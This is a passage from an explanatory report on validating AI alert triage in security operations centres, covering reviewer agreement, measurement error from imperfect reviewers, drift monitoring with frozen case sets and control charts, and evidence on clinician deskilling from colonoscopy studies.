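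Agreement between reviewers also varies in other fields. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written four-level scale to rate suicide risk in 20 online posts, and their weighted kappas were 0.94 to 0.96. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinicians judged computer-generated alerts about patients, and kappas in one group of reviewers ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two researchers judged whether possible software failures were real, with a kappa of 0.63. These figures are only roughly comparable because kappa depends on how common each answer is and the psychiatrists rated only 20 posts.

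A good agreement figure may also cover only part of the task. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for two annotators of threat reports, but this was calculated only for passages that both had highlighted. In one report, one annotator highlighted 22 passages and the other 19. By one of the study's three matching methods, 11 passages matched, and the annotators assigned the same technique to eight of them. Alpha for that report was 0.67, although the annotators fully agreed on only eight of 30 distinct passages.

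Much of the work in triage is finding the relevant evidence. Two analysts may interpret a mailbox rule the same way once they see it, but only one of them may think to look for it.

Written rules can lead all analysts to make the same mistake. A SOC's playbook might tell analysts to close an alert for a foreign login whenever the user has a matching flight booking. If a thief on the user's hotel network logs in as that user, every analyst will close the alert. The analysts will agree with one another even though they are wrong, and the AI will probably follow the same rule.

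### Comparing experts with the facts

Roden and Layman fixed the correct answers to a set of alerts, then tested 51 people on them. The alerts were for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. The participants, who were not necessarily professional analysts, had a playbook explaining how to interpret details such as travel times and the type of internet provider. On average, about 75% of them judged an alert correctly, but only 16% did so for the hardest alert.

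Several harmless alerts in which a phone abroad connected through its home country misled many participants, even though the playbook mentioned that this often happens. Roden and Layman suggest that some participants may have missed or forgotten this rule.

The facts are much harder to establish outside a constructed test. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared expert opinion with 6,639 public incident reports. About 29 practitioners had scored the risks of applications built on large language models for OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks. The expert and incident rankings agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), and the true agreement could be anything from worse than chance to moderate.

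Prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that an AI will read, ranked first with the experts but 12th in the incident data. Misinformation ranked 13th with the experts but second in the incident data.

The experts may still have been right, because they rated importance, while the incident ranking measured frequency. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, suggest that defences stop many prompt injection attacks before they become public incidents. They also point out that new threats have little incident history.

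The incident data had its own errors. AI models sorted the reports into categories and got between 13% and 93% right, depending on the category. More than a third of the reports fit none of the categories because they described other kinds of harm, such as biased hiring software.

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because tests with four leading AI models gave no reason to reorder the results. But these tests show only that the incident ranking depends little on which model sorts the reports, and they provide little evidence about whether the experts were right.

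Even labels from careful human review can be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues examined TRAM, a widely used collection of labelled threat reports, and found that some labels had no support in the text and some clearly described techniques had no label. They re-labelled 21 of the reports before using them as a test. A SOC's records of confirmed incidents are also incomplete, because they leave out intrusions that nobody discovered.

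### What counts as experience?

Years of service are a poor guide to accuracy, although they are the easiest qualification to check. In the CVSS survey, participants who had used CVSS for more years did no better, and neither did those who rated their knowledge of the documentation highly. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered factual questions about the documents. About 30% of participants had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance.

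Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues in which accuracy did rise with work experience. That study compared students with professionals, while everyone in the later survey already used CVSS. Both results could be right if people learn a lot at first and little after that. The least experienced analysts in the Microsoft trial caught more attacks than the rest, which is another reason for caution.

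Experience improves judgement mainly when people find out about their mistakes. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never hear about it, and can repeat the mistake for ten years.

Peer reputation is another common way to choose experts. The psychologists Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002) discuss its weaknesses in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*. Colleagues may choose somebody who is popular or senior, or who shares their assumptions. Agreement among experts has a related problem, because a whole group can be wrong.

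Shanteau and Weiss proposed a measure that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The judge rates a set of cases, some of them more than once, and researchers calculate

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an analyst's ratings vary between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the analyst rates the same case again. An analyst who rates every incident "high" is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate at all. One who rates a serious intrusion "critical" in March and the same intrusion "low" in June is highly inconsistent. A good score requires both discrimination and consistency.

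CWS can rule out a poor reviewer, but it can't prove that a reviewer is accurate. An analyst who always rated foreign logins "high" and domestic ones "low" would score very well, even if the country had nothing to do with the threat. A SOC could use it for risk scores, where the correct number is never known, but the SOC needs some cases with known answers to test accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues tested their annotators' accuracy directly. Annotators needed relevant qualifications, experience or published research, and had to label at least 80% of 30 example sentences correctly. During the main work, the researchers mixed 15 sentences with known answers into each annotator's queue and re-reviewed the work of anyone who scored below 85%.

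Short tests like these catch only clearly unsuitable reviewers. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least 24 out of 30. A SOC can learn more by keeping a record for each reviewer across many rounds, with separate results for different kinds of alert, because an expert in malware may be a beginner at judging suspicious logins.

### When attacks are rare

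A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on how often attacks appear in the queue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

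Even specialists can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) mixed mammograms with known answers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

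Reading logs is different from searching an image, so the effect in a SOC may be larger or smaller. The closest evidence is from Roden and Layman. They gave one group of participants a queue in which half of the alerts were real, and another group a queue in which about 14% were. Average accuracy per alert was almost the same, at 75% and 76%. However, 14% is still far above the base rate in most SOCs, and the task typically took about 15 minutes. The second group could also have missed a larger share of attacks but matched the first group's average by judging harmless alerts more accurately.

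A reviewer's test score may not apply to a validation sample. Someone who catches 80% of attacks in an exercise where half the cases are real attacks may catch a smaller share in a random sample of closed alerts. The safest approach is for a SOC to test reviewers on a mix of cases close to the one they will see.

### What an imperfect reviewer does to the score

Even a fairly good reviewer can make an AI look much worse than it is. Suppose 10% of alerts are attacks. The AI has a recall of 90% and the reviewer has a recall of 80%, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to miss an attack that the AI missed than one it caught.

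Of 4,000 alerts, 400 are attacks and 3,600 are harmless. The AI and the reviewer both recognise 400 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 288 of the attacks. Both wrongly flag 3,600 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 9 of the harmless alerts. The same method gives the other combinations.

| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both say attack | 288 | 9 | 297 |
| Only the reviewer says attack | 32 | 171 | 203 |
| Only the AI says attack | 72 | 171 | 243 |
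| Both say harmless | 8 | 3,249 | 3,257 |
| Total | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

The validation team sees only the last column. The reviewer labelled 500 alerts (297 + 203) as attacks, and the AI flagged 297 of them. The AI's measured recall is therefore 297/500, or 59%, although it caught 90% of the actual attacks. Its measured precision is 297/540, or 55%, compared with a true figure of 67%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *R* and *F* are the AI's recall and false-alarm rate, and *r* and *f* are the reviewer's, then

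measured recall = [*b* × *R* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *F* × *f*] / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

As in Microsoft's trial, most of the measurement error comes from harmless alerts that the reviewer labelled as attacks. The AI appears to have missed 203 attacks, but 171 of those were harmless alerts that it correctly closed. Even a perfect AI would have a measured recall of only 64%, because 180 of the reviewer's 500 "attacks" were harmless.

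The problem gets worse as attacks become rarer, because there are more harmless alerts for the reviewer to mistake for attacks.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Measured recall of this AI | Measured recall of a perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 85% | 94% |
| 10% | 59% | 64% |
| 1% | 17% | 14% |

At a base rate of 1%, the perfect AI scores lower than the imperfect one because some of the imperfect AI's false alarms happen to match the reviewer's and so count as attacks caught.

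When the mistakes are independent, attacks that the reviewer misses affect measured recall less than false alarms do. If the reviewer missed a fifth of the attacks but never raised a false alarm, measured recall would still be 90%, because the attacks the reviewer recognised would be a fair sample of all attacks. Reducing the reviewer's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise measured recall from 59% to 81%. A team with limited time should therefore start by rechecking the alerts that the reviewer called attacks. There are only 500 of these in the example, compared with 3,500 that the reviewer called harmless.

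Using more reviewers also helps if their mistakes are independent. If three reviewers like this one decided by majority, measured recall would be 84%. But a majority can be wrong when many people misunderstand the same rule, as the answers on Scope in the CVSS survey show.

### When the AI and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Mistakes that the AI and the reviewer share make the AI look better than it is. In the extreme case, the reviewer misses every attack that the AI misses, and both raise the same false alarms. The AI would then have flagged all 500 alerts that the reviewer labelled as attacks, and its measured recall would be 100%. If their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, measured recall would be 56%. The AI's true recall is 90% in both cases, but its measured recall could be anywhere from 56% to 100%, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

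Experienced analysts and the AI they check are likely to share some mistakes. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a triage system called AACT that learns by imitating analysts' past actions, so it can pick up their mistakes too. Missing evidence is another cause. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares five ways of using AI to investigate the same alerts, and all five missed 26 of the 225 attacks. For two of those 26, the alert's content was identical to that of harmless activity, so a human reviewer with only that content couldn't have told them apart either.

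Statistical methods can correct for the reviewer's errors, but they need some information or assumption about how far those errors overlap with the AI's.

### Matters of fact and matters of policy

The examples so far involve questions of fact, such as whether a thief logged in to the accountant's account, which the reviewer can get right or wrong. Many security decisions also depend on how much risk an organisation will accept. An expert who speaks for the organisation partly determines the right answer in those cases.

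The decision to escalate is an example. An alert is worth investigating if the expected harm from ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of an unnecessary investigation. If a missed attack costs *M* hours and an unnecessary investigation costs *I* hours, the organisation should escalate when the probability of an attack is above

*I* / (*I* + *M*)

With the earlier figures of 100 hours and one hour, the threshold is about 1%. A small organisation with little to lose might lose nine hours to a missed attack, so its threshold would be 10%. Suppose analysts at both organisations agree that an alert has a 5% chance of being an attack. The first organisation should escalate it and the small one should close it.

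Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend that SOC leaders set these costs explicitly and update them every quarter. Otherwise each analyst has to guess them, which may partly explain why their three analysts escalated such different shares of the same alerts. An AI can't match a threshold that nobody has written down, and a validation would count the mismatch as the AI's error.

CVSS is designed to separate the two kinds of judgement. The basic score describes the flaw itself and should be the same whoever calculates it. Optional scores adjust it for the organisation's systems and for current conditions, such as whether a patch exists. Only 55% of participants in the CVSS survey used these optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adjust the basic score.

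Wunder and colleagues found that some participants gave the same flaw a different severity label nine months later. The flaws had not changed, so at least one of the two labels was wrong. Differences in risk tolerance can justify two organisations patching the same flaw at different times, but they don't justify this inconsistency, because the participants were calculating the base score, which doesn't take risk tolerance into account.

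A validation team can separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the policy by asking reviewers two questions. The reviewer first estimates how likely the activity is to be malicious, then chooses an action under the organisation's written policy. If two reviewers disagree about the likelihood, they need more evidence. If they agree about the likelihood but choose different actions, the policy is unclear, and whoever is responsible for the risk should decide what it requires. Until then, the team should record the case as a gap in the policy and leave it out of the AI's error rate.

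## When agreement changes over time, what has changed?

Suppose an AI agreed with analysts on 94% of a random sample of alerts in January and on 88% in April. The AI may have become worse, but the alerts, the organisation's standard or the reviewers may also have changed. Such changes over time are called drift. The right response depends on the cause. If an update made the AI worse, the SOC should go back to the old version. If the analysts have become careless, retraining the AI to match them would make it worse.

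The team should first check whether chance could explain the fall in agreement. With 400 alerts in each sample, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points, so something has probably changed. With 100 in each, it runs from a 14-point fall to a 2-point rise, so the team should check more alerts before looking for a cause.

### Four possible causes

The AI can change without anyone at the SOC changing it. A vendor may update the model or edit its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every case. The AI can also lose a source of data. If its access to the travel-booking system expires, it no longer has a record of the accountant's flight to Brazil and may start escalating genuine trips.

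Even a small edit to a prompt can affect a model's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding tool in April 2026 to keep the model's answers short. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction.

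Faults in the computers that run a model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made the company's models give worse answers in August and September 2025, although nobody had meant to change the models. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers.

Providers may change a model without telling customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on the 19 run by OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers became worse.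 Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply.

The second possible cause is a change in the mix of cases. A company might install backup software that reads thousands of files quickly, much as ransomware does. If the AI has never seen the program, it may escalate every alert about it while the analysts close them all. The proportions of familiar case types can also change. The agent in *SIR-Bench*, for example, was worse at dismissing false alarms about password guessing than those about misconfiguration, so a wave of false alarms about password guessing would lower its average.

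The organisation's standard can change too. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a study of AI triage by researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, gives the example of a known sign of an attack, such as a hostile network address. Analysts escalate alerts about it until the company blocks it at the edge of the network, after which they can dismiss them. An AI that keeps escalating these alerts after the block is now wrong, although it has not changed. The same problem occurs in medicine, where *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift.

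Finally, the reviewers may have changed. More lenient analysts may have replaced strict ones. Those who stayed may have become more cautious after a breach, or lost skill because the AI now does most of the triage.

### Separating the causes with a frozen case set

A frozen case set is a fixed collection of past cases that the team scores again at each validation. The simplest one is the January sample, saved with its evidence, the AI's answers and the reference judgements. In April, the team makes three comparisons.

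The team runs the current AI on the January evidence and compares its answers with the January reference judgements. Because the evidence and the reference judgements are unchanged, a lower score than in January suggests that the AI has changed. The AI's answers vary a little from run to run, so the team should run the set several times.

Analysts then re-read part of the January set, mixed with new alerts so that they don't know which cases are old. If their answers differ from January's by more than usual, the reviewers or their standard have changed. Some differences are normal, because even one expert sometimes judges the same case differently the second time. The team therefore needs to know how often two analysts disagreed in January.

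School testing has used this method, called "trend scoring", for years. NCES, the US government's centre for education statistics, asks markers on its national school assessment to re-score answers from the previous assessment. For questions with two or three possible scores, agreement between the old and new marks should be within 8% of the agreement between markers in the previous assessment. A larger gap prompts an investigation.

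For the third comparison, the team divides the fresh April sample by whether each kind of alert was present in January.

Suppose the AI now agrees with the January reference judgements on 375 of the 400 January alerts, down from 376 originally. Analysts re-read 200 of those alerts and match the January answers about as often as two January analysts matched each other. In the fresh sample, 320 alerts are of familiar kinds, and the AI agrees with the analysts on 301 of them (94%). The other 80 come from a cloud service that the company installed in March, and the AI agrees on only 51 of those (64%). Overall agreement on the fresh sample is therefore 352 of 400 (88%), and the new service accounts for the whole fall from January's 94%.

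Other causes would leave different patterns.

| What changed | AI re-run on January alerts | Analysts re-reading January alerts | Fresh April sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI | Agreement falls | Usual consistency | Falls on familiar alerts too |
| The mix of cases | Stays at 94% | Usual consistency | Falls mainly on new kinds, or common kinds have become rarer |
| The standard | Stays at 94% | Answers change where a new rule applies | Falls mainly where the new rule applies |
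| The reviewers | Stays at 94% | Answers change with no new rule to explain it | Falls on familiar alerts, perhaps only with some reviewers |

A changed standard and changed reviewers are the hardest to tell apart, because both produce different answers to old cases. A dated record of policy changes helps most. The team can also give analysts the January policy for half of the re-read cases and the April policy for the other half. If they reproduce the January answers only under the January policy, the standard has changed. This test is imperfect, since analysts who have followed a new rule for months may find it hard to set aside.

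### How these comparisons can mislead

An overall score can hide changes in individual cases. If an update corrects the AI's answers on 12 frozen cases and makes its answers wrong on 12 others, agreement stays the same, even if those 12 others are all attacks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that updates to language models can raise average accuracy while making some individual answers worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini misjudged 28.0% of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly, but with another it misjudged only 11.5%. The team should therefore compare the old and new answers case by case and read every attack that the AI newly misses.

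Replaying saved evidence doesn't test the AI's connections to live data. If the AI has lost access to travel bookings, it will still see the accountant's flight in the January file and score 94%, while agreement on fresh foreign logins falls. Logs of which tools the AI used, and which returned nothing, would show that the lost access caused the fall, which could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the cases.

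A replay can miss other faults too. One of the bugs Anthropic reported in April 2026 made its coding tool discard earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A frozen set run in one batch would not have triggered it. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users had reported. Three changes had affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

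Changes can also cancel out. If an update makes the AI miss more attacks and new reviewers miss the same ones, agreement may stay at 94%. The team should run the frozen set on schedule even when agreement looks steady.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that how a team picks cases for re-reading can by itself make markers look stricter or more lenient than before. Suppose that in January, one analyst called 100 of 1,100 alerts attacks. A second analyst agreed on 80 of those and called 20 of the other 1,000 attacks, so both called 100 alerts attacks. In April, the team picks 50 of the first analyst's "attacks" and 50 of the "harmless" alerts for re-reading. Analysts who judge exactly as before will call about 41 of them attacks, 40 from the first group and one from the second. The drop from the original 50 looks like growing leniency.

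Donoghue and Sgammato recommend analysing each group separately. In their simulations, only this kind of analysis detected drift reliably. In this example, the team would check whether April's analysts confirm about 80% of the original "attacks" and label about 2% of the "harmless" alerts as attacks, as the second analyst did in January.

### REFINE: testing an AI on later alerts

Chen and colleagues' study shows how an AI's performance can change from one period to the next in a real SOC. The AI follows a written set of triage rules called a skill. A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then repeatedly revises it based on the AI's mistakes. REFINE accepts a skill only if the AI escalates every threat among the 100 alerts, and it picks the most accurate skill that passes. If none passes, people continue to triage the alerts.

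The researchers did this for four types of alert at a large company, then tested each skill on 150 alerts from a later period. They took the labels from the analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate, so accuracy is the rate of agreement with the analysts, and recall is also relative to their decisions. The results are averages over three runs.

| Alert type | Threats in later test | Recall, earlier set | Recall, later test | Accuracy, earlier set | Accuracy, later test |
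| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails | 66 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78% | 63% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 60 | 1.0 | 0.807 | 76% | 78% |
| Theft of Windows credentials | 19 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91% | 54% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% | 98% |

Recall on the earlier sets is perfect because REFINE rejects any skill that scores lower. The evidence therefore comes from the later tests, which vary in strength. Catching all 66 phishing threats is consistent with a true recall as low as 96%, while catching five out of five is consistent with one as low as 55%. Caution also helped recall in the phishing test, where the AI closed only about a third of the harmless emails.

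For suspicious programs, a recall of 0.807 means that the AI missed about 12 of the 60 threats. Two competing methods for revising an AI's instructions did much worse, with recalls of 0.49 and 0.58. The same AI without any skill reached 0.773, so the skill helped it catch only about two more threats. Accuracy rose slightly while recall fell, so the problem can't be seen from accuracy alone.

The credential alerts are a well-documented example of a changed mix of cases. Almost all of them came from the same detection rule in both periods, but 87.7% of the harmless alerts in the later period involved programs absent from the earlier set, including new security tools and newly introduced office software. The AI correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts about familiar programs and 47.4% of those about new ones. Chen and colleagues found this by splitting the later sample the same way as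 the April sample above. Because analysts did not re-read the earlier alerts, we can't tell from the study whether their standard also changed.

### When REFINE renews its rules, and what it throws away

REFINE has two triggers for writing a new skill. The first is a single missed threat, found when people check a sample of the auto-closed alerts and see one that the AI should have escalated. The second is a statistically significant fall in accuracy, for example to more than two standard deviations below a rolling baseline, which can act before anyone has found a missed threat. The published experiments don't test replacing a skill, so they can't show how well either trigger works.

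The first trigger depends on how many closures people check and whether they recognise threats. The second can fail when agreement declines slowly, because the rolling baseline declines too. Suppose a team checks 100 alerts a week and agreement falls by half a point each week, from 94% to 88% over 12 weeks. Each week's agreement is only a little over one point below the average of the previous four weeks, while two standard deviations are about five points.

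After either trigger, REFINE builds a new set of alerts from the most recent period and starts again. It discards the old cases because their answers may be out of date. If the set still contained alerts about the hostile address from before the company blocked it, the requirement of perfect recall would force the AI to keep escalating them.

That makes sense for teaching the AI, but it leaves the SOC without a fixed point of comparison. If accuracy is 91% on last year's set and 94% on this year's, the AI may have improved or the alerts may have become easier. Renewal can also hide a decline in the reviewers' judgement. If analysts start dismissing real attacks, REFINE will treat their decisions as the new standard, the AI will learn to dismiss the same attacks, and agreement will recover.

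A SOC can avoid this by teaching the AI with recent cases while keeping a separate frozen set for measurement. When the policy changes, the team adds a new answer to each affected case and keeps the old one with its date, so it can score the AI against the old or the new policy. The team should find out why agreement fell before it lets the AI learn from the latest decisions.

### Ageing, memory and leaks

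A frozen set of cases becomes less representative every month. Within a year, it may contain none of the company's new software or the attackers' new methods. One solution is to replace a quarter of the cases every three months and score the outgoing and incoming cases together for one round. This preserves some continuity, but comparisons across several years will still be weak.

Reviewers may remember old cases when they re-read them. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) summarises research on people who view the same medical images twice. After a few minutes to a few days, viewers recognised images slightly more often than chance, while viewers in one study had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. Among 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results, the median gap was only 14 days. Three months is probably long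 enough for a routine alert, but not for an intrusion that kept the whole team at work over a weekend. The team should leave such cases out of the re-reading, though it can still run the AI on them.

Frozen cases can also leak into the AI's training data if a vendor trains its model on the SOC's past decisions. This has the same effect as the SOC adding the answers to the documents the AI consults. One warning sign is a much higher score on frozen cases than on fresh ones of the same kind.

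*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of language models that grade essays, tested for leaks by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely its continuation matched the original. The test flagged no leaks, but this kind of test checks for memorised text and could miss a model that had learned only the verdicts.

The same study supports the use of a small frozen set. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model graded more strictly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Re-grading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, and the smallest change needed about 100. A SOC would need more cases, because a decision to close or escalate carries less information than a grade out of 1,000. One provider withdrew a model during the study, so a SOC should save each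 model version's answers while the version is available, as it may not be able to run it again later.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

The frozen set helps explain a change once the team has noticed it. To notice one, the team can use a control chart, as factories do. On the classic type, the Shewhart chart, the team plots a figure such as weekly agreement and investigates if it falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations from the normal level. If the team checks 100 alerts a week and agreement is normally 94%, one standard deviation is about 2.4 points and the lower limit is about 87%, so a single week at 88% would not prompt an investigation.

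A Shewhart chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and gives the formula in this form:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *K*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's disagreement rate, *μ* is the normal rate, and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below zero. The team investigates when the sum passes a threshold, *H*. Common settings are half a standard deviation for *K* and five standard deviations for *H*, which in this example are about 1.2 and 12 points.

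Suppose disagreement is normally 6%, and after an update it is 9%, 8%, 10%, 9%, 8%, 10% and 9% in successive weeks. The first week adds 9 − 6 − 1.2 = 1.8 points. The sum then rises to 2.6, 5.4, 7.2, 8.0, 10.8 and 12.6, and passes the threshold in the seventh week. No single week comes near the Shewhart limit of about 13%. Because *μ* is fixed, a slow decline can't shift the baseline.

JMP, which makes statistical software, publishes average waiting times for the two charts. With one sample a week, they are as follows.

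| Size of change | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change (time between false alarms) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so a SOC can reasonably use both. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, likewise recommends cumulative sums for changes of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The team also needs a separate chart for missed attacks, because most of the alerts counted in the agreement rate are harmless.

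A chart with a lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Reducing *H* from five standard deviations to four shortens the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation change from about 10 weeks to 8, but false alarms then come about every 168 weeks instead of every 465. That may be worthwhile for one chart, but a SOC with 20 charts, one for each type of alert, would get a false alarm about every 8 weeks.

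*KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for medical risk models, compared alarm thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations and recommends none as a default. In one group of patients, the highest threshold produced no false alarms but lengthened the delay during which a worsening model would keep scoring patients. *KAISEN* recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance by weighing the harm from delay against the work each false alarm creates. Average delays can also make a high threshold look better than it is, because they leave out the cases in which the alarm never sounded.

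All of these charts need analysts to review a sample every week. A SOC can also monitor measures that need no review, such as the share of alerts the AI closes or the mix of alerts it receives. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes a radiology service that applies cumulative sums to the AI's outputs for this reason. Ndichu and colleagues list several automatic drift detectors that a SOC could use in a similar way, including the Page-Hinkley test, a form of cumulative sum.

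These detectors can raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the population stability index, a popular measure of change in incoming data, often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. A stricter statistical threshold reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. Even a correct alarm can have more than one explanation. If the AI suddenly closes 97% of alerts instead of 94%, a noisy new detection rule may be producing more harmless alerts, or the AI may be dismissing attacks that it used to escalate.

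## Do reviewers lose skill when AI does the work, and what does that do to the validation?

Reviewers can get worse at judging alerts even if the AI, the alerts and the organisation's policy stay the same. The AI may cause this by taking over the work that kept them in practice. Blind review doesn't prevent it, because reviewers still judge each case with whatever skill they have left.

### Lost skill, missing skill and reduced effort

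Deskilling is the loss of an ability. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes it to long disuse and points out that each decision to let the AI do a task may be reasonable on its own. An analyst who could once trace an intruder through mailbox logs might no longer know where to look after two years of reading AI summaries.

A junior analyst who joined after the team adopted AI may never have learned this skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review about ultrasound, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become able to recognise its mistakes. Such an analyst needs initial training rather than a refresher.

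Analysts may also try less hard while help is available. In that case, their ability is intact, and their performance should recover soon after they start working alone.

A SOC can't tell these problems apart from one low test score. It needs to know how the analyst performed before using AI and how they perform after a few weeks without it. *AI as Teammate* says deskilling is easier to detect than the other harms it discusses, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But a SOC can detect it this way only if it tested its analysts before introducing AI.

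### The Polish colonoscopy study

The strongest direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after.

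Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of relying on AI, describes these colonoscopies as randomly assigned and concludes that AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities. But the assignment by date only decided which patients got AI after it was introduced. The 6-point fall comes from comparing the earlier and later periods, and patients were not randomised between them.

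Other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection.

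The results with AI switched on suggest that something else may also have changed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The difference could be chance, but trials usually find that AI raises detection. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as a possible reason why rates fell most at the best centres. It would not by itself explain why the average across all the centres fell.

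The study's other measures are weak evidence against real skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that such a loss is hard to reconcile with these measures because they did not fall significantly. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

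Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the doctors were also unlikely to lose much skill to AI in that time. Reduced effort seems a better explanation, and the researchers suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

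### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor in the trial worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

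| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
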